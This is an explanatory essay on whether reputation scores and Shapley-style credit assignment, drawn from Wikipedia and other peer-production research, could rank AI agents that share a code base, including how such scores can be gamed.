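# Reputation scores from online collaboration as a way to rank AI agents

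## What it means to score a contributor by effect on shared work

A reputation score is a number that a system computes for an identity from how other participants have treated its past contributions. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other, and the site subtracts each member's negative ratings from the positive ones. Researchers have also scored Wikipedia contributors without asking for ratings, by checking whether later editors kept or undid what they had written. The same calculation could rank AI agents that work on a common product. It is less clear whether the ranking would mean much, because the designers of these scores could rely on facts about human contributors that may not hold for software.

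Wikipedia is an example of peer production, in which many people work on a shared product, such as an encyclopedia or a code base, mostly without a single employer directing or paying them. Benkler, in *Peer Production and Cooperation*, describes such groups as "organized principally by neither price signals nor organizational hierarchy". A firm has managers to assess its staff, and a market has prices, but peer production needs another source of information about its contributors. The obvious one is how they treat one another's work.

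An author's score is most useful for work that nobody has checked yet. Adler and de Alfaro (2007) point out in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* that long-lived text hardly needs its author's score, because every later editor of the page has in effect approved it by leaving it in place. New text has not had that review, so the author's record has to substitute for it. The record is a modest substitute. On the Italian Wikipedia, editors deleted 6.36% of new text by low-scoring authors in the next revision, compared with 3.87% of all new text, so most of what low-scoring authors wrote still stayed.

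### Several agents in one code base

Suppose a company puts six AI agents to work on one code base. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and changes its surroundings along the way. Each agent reads the code, picks a problem from a list, writes a change and commits it to a version-control system, which stores every earlier version of the code and records which account made each change. Agent A writes a function that reads dates from customer files. Two days later, agent B extends the function to handle a second date format. Agent C, while working on a slow page, removes both A's function and B's extension and restores the older code.

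B and C have both acted as judges of A. A judge is any participant whose edit, vote or rating changes another participant's score, whether or not they meant to judge anything. B's task, for example, was only to handle another date format. A content-driven reputation is a score that a system computes from what later contributors keep or undo, without asking for ratings. If the company instead had B and C grade A's function from one to five and averaged the grades, the result would be a user-driven reputation.

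Researchers call a setting multi-agent when several agents act in the same environment and the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Suppose six agents spend a month writing code for a company's product. Agent A's function is useful only if other code calls it, and agent B's extension works only if A's function does. At the end of the month, the company has one product, working or broken, rather than a separate result for each agent.

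Nobody in this company gives the agents an explicit reward, meaning a number that the environment or a designer assigns to an agent for its results and that training or pay then pushes the agent to increase. A chess program in training gets such a number from every game, and the six agents probably got plenty of them before they worked on this code. The code base has test results, customer complaints and a long edit history, but no rule that turns these into a number for A. A reputation score is a way to get a number from the edit history afterwards.

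### Skill ratings, trust and reward

Reputation scores look much like Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. For two players rated R₁ and R₂, the Elo formula predicts that the first will score 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 1600 should thus average 0.76 against a player rated 1400. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the actual result minus the predicted one. If K is 20, the stronger player gains 4.8 rating points for a win and loses 15.2 for a loss.

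The rules of chess settle who won, and the loser's opinion of the winner's play has no bearing on it. A code base has no such games. Agent A repairs dates while agent D writes documentation, and no result compares the two, so the conduct of other participants has to take the place of the result. The other party's number also does a different job. In Elo a strong opponent makes a win worth more because the win was harder to get. In Adler and de Alfaro's score a high-scoring judge moves an author's score further because the designers give that judge's decisions more credence. (Public chatbot leaderboards run Elo-like formulas on people's votes between two answers. That brings judges in, but the contest is still head to head, and the answers never become parts of one product.)

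A skilled contributor can therefore have a poor reputation score. Adler and de Alfaro note that later editors regularly replace good edits to articles on current events. An agent that the company assigns to fast-changing code would have the same problem, however well it programs.

Personal trust also differs from reputation in that it can draw on private knowledge. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation," where the speaker knows something, perhaps from years of dealings, that outweighs the public record. Trust also has a scope. In another of Jøsang's examples, Alice relies on Bob as a babysitter and Bob relies on Eric as a mechanic, but this gives Alice no reason to leave her child with Eric. A single score per agent loses both the private knowledge and the scope, though the company could preserve scope by keeping separate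 scores for, say, database code and documentation.

What to do with a score also depends on the stakes. Jøsang describes people in a fire drill who refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on a worn rope, but would use it in a real fire. Their estimate of the rope is the same in both cases, and only the stakes differ. The company might accept a change to a help page from an agent with a middling score, but require a review when the same agent changes the payment system.

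A reputation score starts as a record, but it can begin to act as a reward once something depends on it. Adler and de Alfaro proposed that a wiki could bar low-scoring authors from controversial pages. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008) observe in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* that reputation confers status and can decide who may edit prominent information. On eBay, better records are associated with higher selling prices. With AI agents, the score can shape behaviour more directly. If the developer trains the agents to raise the score, it becomes an explicit reward in the full sense. If the operator merely copies the high-scoring agents and shuts down the rest, the population can drift towards whatever raises the score even if no agent pursues it.

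Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a public score can shape behavior without directly entering any agent's reward. His simulation pairs learning agents at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents are Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of the long-term payoff of each action in each situation. Each agent sees its own and its partner's reputation, which is either good or bad. A central rule, the social norm, updates reputations after every round. Under a norm called Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with a partner whose reputation is good or defecting against one whose reputation is bad, and gets a bad one otherwise.

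A population of 500 Q-learners reached stable cooperation under two norms, Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Under the other norms compared, including one that credits all cooperation regardless of the partner's standing, it collapsed into mutual defection. The game doesn't directly reward a good reputation, which helps an agent only because others learn to cooperate with those who have one. That makes it what Chiva Gil calls "a valuable asset". The game is stylised, with two moves and an infallible central scorer, and is very different from a code base. It also has explicit rewards, since the agents learn from its payoffs. But it isolates the effect of the scoring rule, since the choice of norm alone determined whether the population sustained cooperation or collapsed into defection.

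### Three uses of a score and two ways to compute it

Adler and de Alfaro distinguish three kinds of value in a reputation score. A score has prescriptive value when the rules for gaining it define good behaviour and give contributors a reason to follow them. It has descriptive value when it helps people sort contributors and contributions, for instance by flagging a page that a low-scoring author has just changed. It has predictive value when it is statistically related to the quality of the author's future work. They insist on predictive value for Wikipedia because readers and editors need help with new contributions, and because there is no good reason to stop someone from editing a page unless that person's edits are more likely than average to need undoing. A company with six agents has a similar need, since it wants to know which agent's next change can go in after a light review.

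A score can predict well and still do harm as an official measure. Adler and de Alfaro found that a crude score, the count of each author's edits, predicted the survival of later work almost as well as their own score did. They think this is partly because authors whose edits others keep undoing tend to give up or come back under a new name, so their counts stay low. But they argue that if the edit count were announced as the official measure, authors would split their changes into fragments or write robots to make pointless ones.

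Adler and de Alfaro's own score faces a milder version of the same problem. They tested it on the finished histories of the Italian and French Wikipedias. Such a test can establish predictive value but not prescriptive value, because the contributors didn't know that anyone would compute the score and so weren't responding to it. Their rule for edits uses only the next few revisions, with a sharp cut-off. They advise making the cut-off gradual on a live wiki, where contributors could learn where it lies.

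A designer who wants the prescriptive effect has to show people the score. Users then want to know how the system calculates it, and tend to regard a system they can't understand as arbitrary or unfair, according to *Reputation Systems For Open Collaboration*, a 2011 account of WikiTrust, the public tool that grew out of Adler and de Alfaro's work. The WikiTrust team kept user scores hidden and still had to explain to Wikipedia contributors many times how they measured the difference between two versions of a page.

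Adler and de Alfaro divide reputation systems into chronological ones, which update scores one event at a time in the order events happen, and fixpoint ones, which solve for all scores at once. In a chronological system, when C removes A's function, A's score drops by an amount that depends on C's score at that moment. eBay and WikiTrust are both chronological.

A fixpoint system uses the whole network of approvals to find mutually consistent scores. Suppose A gives all its approvals to B, B splits its approvals evenly between A and C, and C gives all its approvals to A. Let each agent's score equal the approval it receives, weighted by the giver's score. Then b = a, c = b/2 and a = b/2 + c, and if the scores must add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, and EigenTrust, which applies the idea to participants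 who rate one another, are both fixpoint systems.

Adler and de Alfaro chose time order mainly because it takes little computation, since a server can update the scores as each edit arrives. The WikiTrust team give a further reason. A new identity in a chronological system starts below the established ones, and if the designer makes it hard to gain reputation from low-scoring judges, creating many new accounts gives their owner little advantage. The drawback is that old judgments are not revised. If C later proves careless, the harm C did to A's score remains, whereas a fixpoint calculation would reduce the weight of all C's past judgments as soon as C's own score fell.

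### The argument from analogy and its five conditions

The case for ranking agents by reputation is an analogy with people. Scores that draw on what happened to a person's past contributions have predicted what happened to later ones. The six agents produce the same sort of record as Wikipedia's editors, so the company should be able to run the same calculation on its edit history and learn whose work to rely on.

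The step that needs support is "the same sort of record". An edit history carries information about quality because of how the people behind it behaved, and two histories can look alike line by line while arising from quite different behaviour. For the inference to go through, at least five things have to be true of the agents that were true enough of the people:

1. Contributions leave a trace that others can inspect.
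2. Judges attend to the work, and judge it independently of the contributor.
3. Identities last, and cost something to replace.
4. Past conduct predicts future conduct.
5. Raising a score costs about as much as doing useful work.

Designers of reputation systems state some of these assumptions outright, build others into their definitions, and mention one in brackets, but they don't list them together.

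The need for a trace is the easiest to find. Adler and de Alfaro build on Wikipedia's record of every version of every article, and Chatterjee and colleagues' defence against manipulation relies on all users being able to inspect the changes behind each gain or loss of reputation. A code base under version control provides at least as good a trace. But a score based on the trace can miss useful work. Adler and de Alfaro had to add a second measure to their score because the survival of new text gave no credit for reordering an article or removing vandalism. In a code base, if agent F finds the cause of a fault and posts it in a message, and agent A commits the one-line repair, the history records only A's contribution.

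Judges' attention is harder to observe. Adler and de Alfaro treat an editor's decision to preserve a passage as a vote of confidence in it, which makes sense only if the editor has read what she left alone. Chatterjee and colleagues make this a formal assumption. In their definition, an author checks an article when she reads it, decides what the best version would be, and saves that version if it differs from the current one. Their guarantee for a wiki whose scores can still grow requires some high-scoring author to edit or check every article at least once in each interval of a fixed length. An agent that changes three lines of a file and ignores the other four hundred hasn't checked those four hundred in this sense, but a content-driven score would still credit whoever wrote them.

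Judges can lose their independence by trading favours, as when eBay buyers and sellers praise each other to get praise in return. They can also make the same mistakes without any bad intent. The WikiTrust team faced this problem when they built Crowdsensus, a system for handling user corrections to business listings on Google Maps. Crowdsensus estimates how truthful each user is from the listings, uses those estimates to work out the correct listings, and repeats the process. In a simulation with 100 users, 1,000 listing details and ten reports on each detail, it got 2.8% of the details wrong, against 7.9% for a method that ignored the users' records. However, the simulated users made their mistakes independently. Real people have only a few ways of learning a restaurant's telephone number, so a hundred matching reports are not a hundred separate checks, and the team had to write new methods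 to allow for that. Similarly, if all six agents in the code base run on the same language model, B may keep A's mistake because B would have made it too.

Jøsang adds the related assumption that all members of the community should judge a thing in roughly the same way. Everyone dislikes a file with a virus in it, but people disagree about music, so in a reputation system that uses music ratings, differences of taste will show up as differences in reliability. Code can have defects that everyone would object to, but some judgments of code are also matters of taste.

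Reputation scores depend on lasting identities, which the Wikipedia researchers knew they could not fully guarantee. Anyone can register a new account there, so a contributor with a bad record can drop it and start again, which is known as whitewashing. To make this pointless, Adler and de Alfaro start new authors at 0.1 on a scale that runs from 0 to 22,026. As a result, the system has to treat honest newcomers like proven offenders. Google Maps had less trouble with whitewashing because established users of Google's products find it a nuisance to run a separate account for map edits. A company can easily create a new account for an AI agent. It also isn't obvious that the account should carry the record, since the model, instructions and tools behind it can each change separately.

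That last possibility also affects whether past work predicts future work. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, judge any reputation system by how well it predicts, and the WikiTrust team ask why anyone would pay attention to scores if low-scoring users were as likely as high-scoring ones to do good work. Even among people, past work is only a loose guide, since contributors whose edits are short-lived make good contributions as well as bad ones. Jøsang allows for change by letting old ratings fade. In each period the system multiplies the accumulated ratings by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and then adds the new ones. With λ at 0.9, a rating from ten periods ago counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of a new one. Fading suits a contributor who changes gradually, but an operator can replace the model behind agent A overnight, and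 the record then describes a system that no longer runs.

Chatterjee and colleagues worry about users who want reputation without doing "useful (and thus, time-consuming) work", a phrase that assumes useful work takes time. They define a version as useful if it brings the article closer to a later version by one high-scoring author than an earlier version by another did. They argue that producing such a version nearly always takes effort, because random insertions and deletions are unlikely to match what a good editor will do next. That is reasonable for a human volunteer. But a language model can produce hundreds of plausible changes, so effort no longer separates the useful ones from the rest. The remaining question is whether there is an easier way to get a high score than doing the work well.

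Users could game the first version of the Wikipedia score in several ways. For example, a user could vandalise a page from a spare account and earn reputation by repairing it from their main one. The WikiTrust team worked hard to close these loopholes before releasing the tool. They later wondered whether they should have released it sooner, since none of the users or researchers who gave them feedback had worried about the weaknesses. This is weak evidence that people would refrain from gaming a score, because WikiTrust did not show anyone's score.

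## Scoring by what later contributors keep

Adler and de Alfaro devised a way to compute a content-driven score for Wikipedia, and Chatterjee and colleagues restated the method more simply a year later. The method compares three versions of a page: the one before an author's edit, the one after it, and a later one by someone else, who acts as the judge. The edit counts as good if it moved the page towards the judge's version.

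### From three versions to a score

The method measures how far apart two versions are by their edit distance, which is roughly the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn one into the other. Let vᵢ be the version before the edit, vⱼ the version after it and vₖ the judge's version, and write d for the distance. The quality of the edit is then

qual = [d(vᵢ, vₖ) − d(vⱼ, vₖ)] / d(vᵢ, vⱼ)

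The top line is the number of words by which the edit brought the page closer to what the judge wanted, and the bottom line is the size of the edit. Suppose agent A adds 100 words to a help page and agent B, editing next, cuts 20 of them. B's version is 80 words away from the original page and 20 words away from A's version, so the quality of A's edit is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. Other responses by B give other values:

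| What B does next | Distance from original to B's version | Distance from A's version to B's | Quality of A's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts 20 of A's 100 words | 80 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Restores the original page | 0 | 100 | −1 |
| Keeps everything and adds 50 words | 150 | 50 | 1 |
| Replaces A's 100 words with 100 others | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

The last row depends on how the designers count replaced words. Adler and de Alfaro take the larger of the numbers of inserted and deleted words, subtract half the smaller, and add an amount for moved text. A replaced word therefore counts as half a word. If they had counted it as one deletion plus one insertion, B's version would be 200 words from A's, and A would get (100 − 200)/100 = −1, the same as for a full revert. *Reputation Systems For Open Collaboration*, a paper by the makers of WikiTrust, reports that under a standard edit distance, users sometimes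 lost reputation when others merely reworded their contributions.

To get from quality to reputation, Chatterjee and colleagues change A's score by

c × d(vᵢ, vⱼ) × qual × log(1.1 + r)

where r is the judge's reputation and c is a constant that sets the scale. Everyone starts at zero in this version, and the 1.1 gives a newcomer's decisions a small positive weight, log 1.1, or about 0.095. A judge with a reputation of 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. If c is 1, B's cut of 20 words raises A's score by about 6 points when B is new and by about 415 when B's reputation is 1,000. Without the logarithm, the researchers found, authors with high reputations had disproportionate power. With equal weights, on the other hand, a good editor would risk too much reputation in a fight with a vandal.

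Multiplying by the size of the edit cancels the ratio's denominator, so A's gain is the 60 words of improvement times B's weight, however long the edit was. A long, careless edit can therefore gain as much as a short, careful one. An author who adds 600 words and has 270 of them cut is also credited with 60 words of improvement, although the edit's quality is only 0.1.

Adler and de Alfaro's original formula was more elaborate and partly dealt with this. It raised the size of an edit to the power 0.6, so an edit ten times as long counted about four times as much. It also had separate rules for text and edits. Under the text rule, an author gained reputation for each of up to ten later versions, in proportion to the share of the new words still present. The edit rule used three later versions and could subtract reputation as well as add it. An author who added 100 words lost reputation only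 if a judge removed more than about 69 of them, compared with 50 under the plain ratio. But the edit rule also multiplied losses by about 19, so a full revert caused a very large loss of reputation. Chatterjee and colleagues dropped the text rule and found that the scores were no worse without it.

Measuring text survival also requires a record of deleted text. If a vandal empties a page and A restores it, a program that compares only the last two versions will credit A with the whole page. Adler and de Alfaro's program therefore keeps deleted passages and recognises them when they return, provided the match is at least four words long.

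### The tests on Wikipedia

Adler and de Alfaro tuned their formula on the Italian Wikipedia (154,621 articles and 714,280 versions) and then applied it to the French one (536,930 articles and 4,837,243 versions). They compared each author's score at the time of an edit with what happened to the edit afterwards. The score depended only on earlier events and the outcome only on later ones, so the author was the only built-in connection between them. An edit counted as short-lived if its average quality over the next three versions was −0.8 or lower. An author counted as low-reputation if their score was in the bottom fifth of a logarithmic scale, which means below about 6.4 out of a possible 22,026.

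On the French Wikipedia, 5.7% of all edits were short-lived, compared with 23.9% of edits by low-reputation authors. Adler and de Alfaro excluded anonymous authors and weighted edits by the number of words affected. In a 2006 report on the same work, they add that low-reputation authors made 7.7% of the edits but 32% of the short-lived ones. Low-reputation authors' edits were therefore about four times as likely as average to be undone, but the score missed two thirds of the short-lived edits, and three quarters of the edits it flagged were not short-lived.

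The results look much better when anonymous authors are included, with low-reputation authors accounting for 82.9% of short-lived edits and 90.4% of short-lived text. But the system can't tell anonymous authors apart, so it gives them all a fixed score of 0.1. The improvement mostly reflects that Wikipedia's editors undo a lot of anonymous work, and flagging edits from people without an account doesn't require a reputation algorithm. For a company whose agents all have names, the lower figures, which exclude anonymous authors, are the relevant ones.

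Adler and de Alfaro also asked seven volunteers to judge 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. The volunteers judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors bad and 19% good, compared with 16% bad and 68% good for short-lived edits by other authors. The researchers considered this a favorable result for the score, because it was better at finding bad edits than short-lived ones. Low-reputation authors had made at least 49% of the short-lived edits that the volunteers considered bad, compared with 19% of all short-lived edits on that Wikipedia.

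I would draw a less comfortable conclusion about survival as a measure of quality.

Established authors lost reputation when editors undid their work, even though that work was usually good. Some of the edits were administrative, such as a notice that a page needed formatting, which someone removed once the page was formatted. In other cases an editor had moved text to another article, and the program recorded this as a deletion. The sample was small and the volunteers often disagreed, but that doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 16% and 66%.

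A plain edit count did nearly as well as the content-driven score. On the French Wikipedia, 21.6% of the edits flagged by the edit count were short-lived, compared with 23.9% for the content-driven score. The edit count caught 28.3% of short-lived edits, and the content-driven score caught 32.2%. For short-lived text, the edit count caught very slightly more on both Wikipedias.

WikiTrust was a Firefox extension that showed the reputation of each passage of text by coloring its background, with darker orange for lower reputation. New text began with a small fraction of its author's reputation and gained more each time a reputable editor changed the page but left that text unchanged. In a test on 1,000 English articles with at least 200 revisions each, 3.4% of the text was in the lower half of the reputation range, but that text made up 66% of what editors deleted from one revision to the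 next. WikiTrust seemed inactive by 2012, and its server was offline by September 2017, but the code is still available.

### Counting readers and allowing for difficult pages

Other measures of survival leave out the judge's reputation. One counts persistent words and gives an author one point per added word for each later revision that keeps it. If B immediately cuts 20 of A's 100 words and the other 80 last through five revisions, A gets 400 points. Another measure gives a point per word each time someone views the page while the word is there. A's 80 words would earn 80,000 points on a page with 1,000 views and 800 on a page with ten.

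Page views add a measure of how many people the work reached, which the quality ratio lacks. For code, the equivalent might be how often a function runs. But a contributor can get a high count by choosing a popular page as much as by writing well, and a reader who opens a page hasn't necessarily checked it.

The choice of page also affects survival itself, because some pages are much harder to change than others. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018), in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, treat each edit as a game between a user and a page, much as Elo treats a game between two chess players. Their basic model gives the probability that an edit survives as

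p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d + b))

where s is the user's skill, d is the difficulty of the page (not a distance here), and b reflects how often edits survive in general. The program estimates all three from past edits. With s and b both at 1, a user has an 88% chance on a page of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a page of difficulty 3. An agent whose edits often fail on difficult pages can therefore still get a high skill estimate, if others fail there more often. A fuller version of the model adds 20 hidden dimensions to allow for specialists, who do well on some subjects and badly on others.

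Yardım and colleagues fitted the model to the first 90% of edits on the French and Turkish Wikipedias and predicted which of the remaining edits would be bad, meaning mostly undone. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the method ranks bad edits above good ones. On the French Wikipedia, which had over 65 million edits, a method that gave every edit the same probability scored 0.131. A model with one number per user, which stands in for an ordinary reputation score, scored 0.313. Adding page difficulty raised this to 0.399, and the fuller model scored 0.413. A classifier built for Wikipedia, with over 80 features such as the number of vulgar words, scored 0.453.

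They also tested the model on 619,419 proposed changes to the Linux kernel. Here it predicted whether a change made it into a release, which is a measure of acceptance rather than survival. The fuller model scored 0.527, compared with 0.491 for the user-only model and 0.505 for a classifier with 21 features. Knowing the component helped less than knowing the article did on Wikipedia, but both tests suggest that a score based only on the contributor leaves out useful information.

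About 20% of the French and Turkish test edits came from users who were not in the model's training data, and its predictions for those edits were much worse. The model also needs many contributors per page to separate skill from difficulty. If agent A is the only one that works on the payment system, we can't tell from the record whether A is weak or the payment system is hard.

### When survival and quality come apart

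The quality ratio requires a later version by another author, so an unread page with no later edits gives its author no credit. But when people edit a page without reading most of it, the formula still credits the text they left unchanged. Measures based on elapsed time count text as surviving even if nobody has opened the page.

A hoax can benefit from this inattention. Suppose someone adds a false but well-written paragraph about a minor historical figure, and ten later editors fix spelling and categories elsewhere in the article. Under Adler and de Alfaro's text rule, the author receives full credit ten times. WikiTrust would also have made the paragraph look steadily more reliable. Unintentional errors can survive in the same way. A language model can write a fluent sentence with a wrong date, and an editor who doesn't know the date has no reason to remove it. Survival is good at detecting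 faults that a passing editor would notice.

Good text can also be removed. When someone rewrites a paragraph, its original author benefits from the half credit for replaced words and from the text rule, since useful text tends to last a while before it is rewritten. Neither helps when editors remove text for reasons unrelated to the writing, as with the moved passages and finished notices in the Italian sample.

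On some pages, established contributors undo whatever outsiders change, even improvements. Weighting by reputation makes this worse. With c at 1, a newcomer loses 691 points when an established contributor with a reputation of 1,000 reverts 100 of the newcomer's words. If the newcomer reverts 100 of the established contributor's words, the established contributor loses about 10. Adler and de Alfaro wanted this imbalance so that good editors could remove vandalism without fear, but it gives the same protection to stubborn editors who revert improvements.

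Allowing for how hard it is to get changes accepted softens the penalty. Yardım and colleagues looked up ten articles that an earlier study had named as the most controversial on the French Wikipedia, including those on Jesus, Islamophobia and nuclear power. All ten ranked among the hardest 2.2% of pages to edit. But the model can't distinguish a page with stubborn defenders from one with high standards. The easiest of the ten, on Sigmund Freud, had since become a featured article, a distinction for the best-written and most neutral pages. In the Linux kernel, only 1.88% of the 796 changes proposed to the hardest component were accepted. The hardest components were generally core ones, where a mistake would be serious and caution may be reasonable.

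### The survival of code by AI agents

Software projects now provide a direct test of these measures on AI agents. An agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined the worry that maintainers merge agents' code quickly and rewrite it soon after. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, tracking each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended. The pull requests date from before August 2025, so the agents were much weaker than those of late 2026.

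Developers or agents had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines by the end, compared with 34.5% of people's lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment an unchanged agent line was 17% less likely to be changed than an unchanged human line in the same project. The advantage came from agents that developers supervise, chiefly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer, did about as well as people. In the first two weeks, there was no clear difference between agents and people.

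These figures give every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain the choice with an invented project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. The choice affects how Devin compares with humans, since its largest pull request supplied 41.6% of its lines. Devin does worse than humans when pull requests count equally (38.0% of its code had changed, against 34.5% of theirs) but better when lines do (23.6% against 30.1%). A reputation score involves the same choice. Adler and de Alfaro's exponent of 0.6 is a compromise between counting every word equally (an exponent of 1) and ignoring the size of an edit (an exponent of 0).

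Such choices can decide the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared agent and human code in 88 ways. For supervised agents, 24 analyses found that the agents' code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no clear difference and one found that it changed sooner. For Devin, 40 of 44 found no clear difference. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But one commit often changes many lines at once, and when they allowed for correlation between lines in the same project, it changed sooner in only three. Comparisons within projects were too imprecise to detect differences smaller than about threefold.

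Other studies disagree, partly because they measured different things. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) also compared how soon agent and human lines change. According to Rahman and colleagues, it found no significant difference overall, but changes to fix defects were 49% more frequent in agent code. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which a fix followed within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Kraishan found that projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often than human ones, even though no agent's code needed more follow-up changes overall.

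A change to a line is weak evidence that something was wrong with it. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate in their follow-up that about one in four commits that modified code fixed a defect, for agents and people alike. The rest added features, tidied up the code or adapted it to a new environment. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written to satisfy an automatic format check, and only 17 of those lines changed in structure. A score based only on the number of changed lines would have counted all 128 against Devin.

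Whether later contributors keep an agent's work also depends on the file. In the first study, Rahman and colleagues predicted whether someone would later change a file that an agent had worked on. The file's size and recent history predicted this better than the words in its code did. Among files that did change, the author's earlier record in the project helped only a little in predicting when. This fits Yardım and colleagues' finding that a score should allow for where someone works. It also means that an agent can score well because it worked on files that people rarely change.

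These studies show that version control largely meets the first of the five conditions, that contributions leave a trace others can inspect. Researchers could follow hundreds of thousands of lines for months after the merge. The trace is a less reliable record of who did the work. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1%, split the work with a person in 21.8%, and made none of the substantive changes in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. If a person repairs an agent's change before the merge, the agent's account gets credit for the repaired version.

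People have done most of the judging so far. In the follow-up study, they made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that modified agents' code. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always revising its own work, which a reputation score would ignore because authors can't judge themselves. Only about 25 commits involved one agent changing another agent's lines. The six agents in the company's code base would judge one another all the time, and these project histories contain very little evidence of how agents do that.

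## Scoring by what would have happened without the agent

A survival score records what later contributors did with an agent's words or lines, and an agent can score well without having made much difference. If agent A writes a function that agent B would have written the next morning, A's lines may last for years, although the company got the function only one night sooner. Conversely, agent F has no lines that could survive, but its diagnosis led to A's one-line repair, and without that diagnosis the fault might still be in the product.

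Measuring an agent's effect in this sense requires a counterfactual, here a description of what would have happened without the agent. Nobody can rerun Wikipedia without one of its editors, but a company can restore its code base to its state on the first of the month and set the other five agents to work on the same list of problems, although this would be expensive.

### Two ways to divide a result

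Suppose the company wants a program that reads 100 customer files, and let v be the number of files it reads correctly. Coders A and B do the same job. Either one alone writes a program that reads 60 correctly, and the two together also reach 60 because the second only repeats the first's work. Agent C reviews code. It produces nothing alone, but it raises the result to 90 when at least one coder is present. In symbols, v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 60, v(C) = 0 and v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 90.

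An agent's leave-one-out value is the outcome with everyone present minus the outcome without that agent. Researchers who train agents on this quantity call it a difference reward. For agent i in a team N,

leave-one-out value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without A, agents B and C still reach 90, so A's value is 0. B's value is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the result falls to 60, so C's value is 30. The three values add up to 30, although the team produced 90.

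To find an agent's Shapley value, we imagine building the team one agent at a time and average how much that agent adds over all possible joining orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

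For a team of n agents the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

The two formulas rank the team in opposite orders, with the reviewer first under leave-one-out and last under Shapley. The right formula depends on what the company wants to decide. If it wants to shut down one agent, leave-one-out gives the right answer, since the company can shut down either A or B without losing any files. But if it shut down both coders because each had scored zero, it would lose all 90 files. Shapley values avoid that mistake, though they don't show that the company can do without either coder while the other stays.

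*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes a way to divide a team's reward among language-model agents. It defends Shapley values as fair because they obey three rules: agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that changes nothing gets none, and the credits add up to the total outcome. A negative value means that an agent makes the team worse, which can't be determined from its lost lines alone.

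### Copies

Because software is easy to copy, a supplier can increase its total credit under the equal-credit rule by registering the same agent more than once. Suppose two agents from different suppliers can each deliver 60 alone, and their joint result is also 60. Each has a Shapley value of 30. If one supplier registers a second copy of its agent under a new name, the joint result is still 60, but there are now three interchangeable agents, each with a value of 20. That supplier collects 40 and its competitor 20. With k copies against one competitor, the supplier collects 60k/(k + 1), or 54 with nine copies.

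The same thing happens in the team with a reviewer. If A splits in two, its combined credit rises from 35 to 45, and B's falls from 35 to 22.5.

A better calculation probably can't fix this. If three agents do the same thing, equal credit means equal shares, and the shares have to add up to 60. Instead, the company has to find out which agents have the same owner and treat them as one. Using extra identities in this way to raise a score is called a Sybil attack.

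Leave-one-out gives copies no advantage because every copy scores zero, but honest agents with overlapping skills also score zero. An indispensable agent loses its whole score if the company adds a backup. Six agents that run on the same language model may have nearly the same abilities, and leave-one-out could then give them almost nothing even if the company couldn't do without their combined work.

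Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how far leave-one-out departs from Shapley values. They had three language-model agents work separately on parts of 50 medical questions, combined the answers and scored the result against a rubric, a weighted list of points to check. Because the agents worked separately, the researchers could score every possible subteam and calculate exact Shapley values. They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the Shapley ranking was 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that judged the contributions directly.

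Exact Shapley values also require many runs, one for each group the agents can form. Three agents form seven groups, six form 63, and 20 form more than a million. Leave-one-out needs only four runs for three agents and seven for six. Randomly sampling the orders in which agents join reduces the number of runs for Shapley values. But when agents read one another's messages, each rerun also changes what the later agents see, and a language model may answer differently the second time anyway. A small difference between two runs may therefore have nothing to do with the missing agent.

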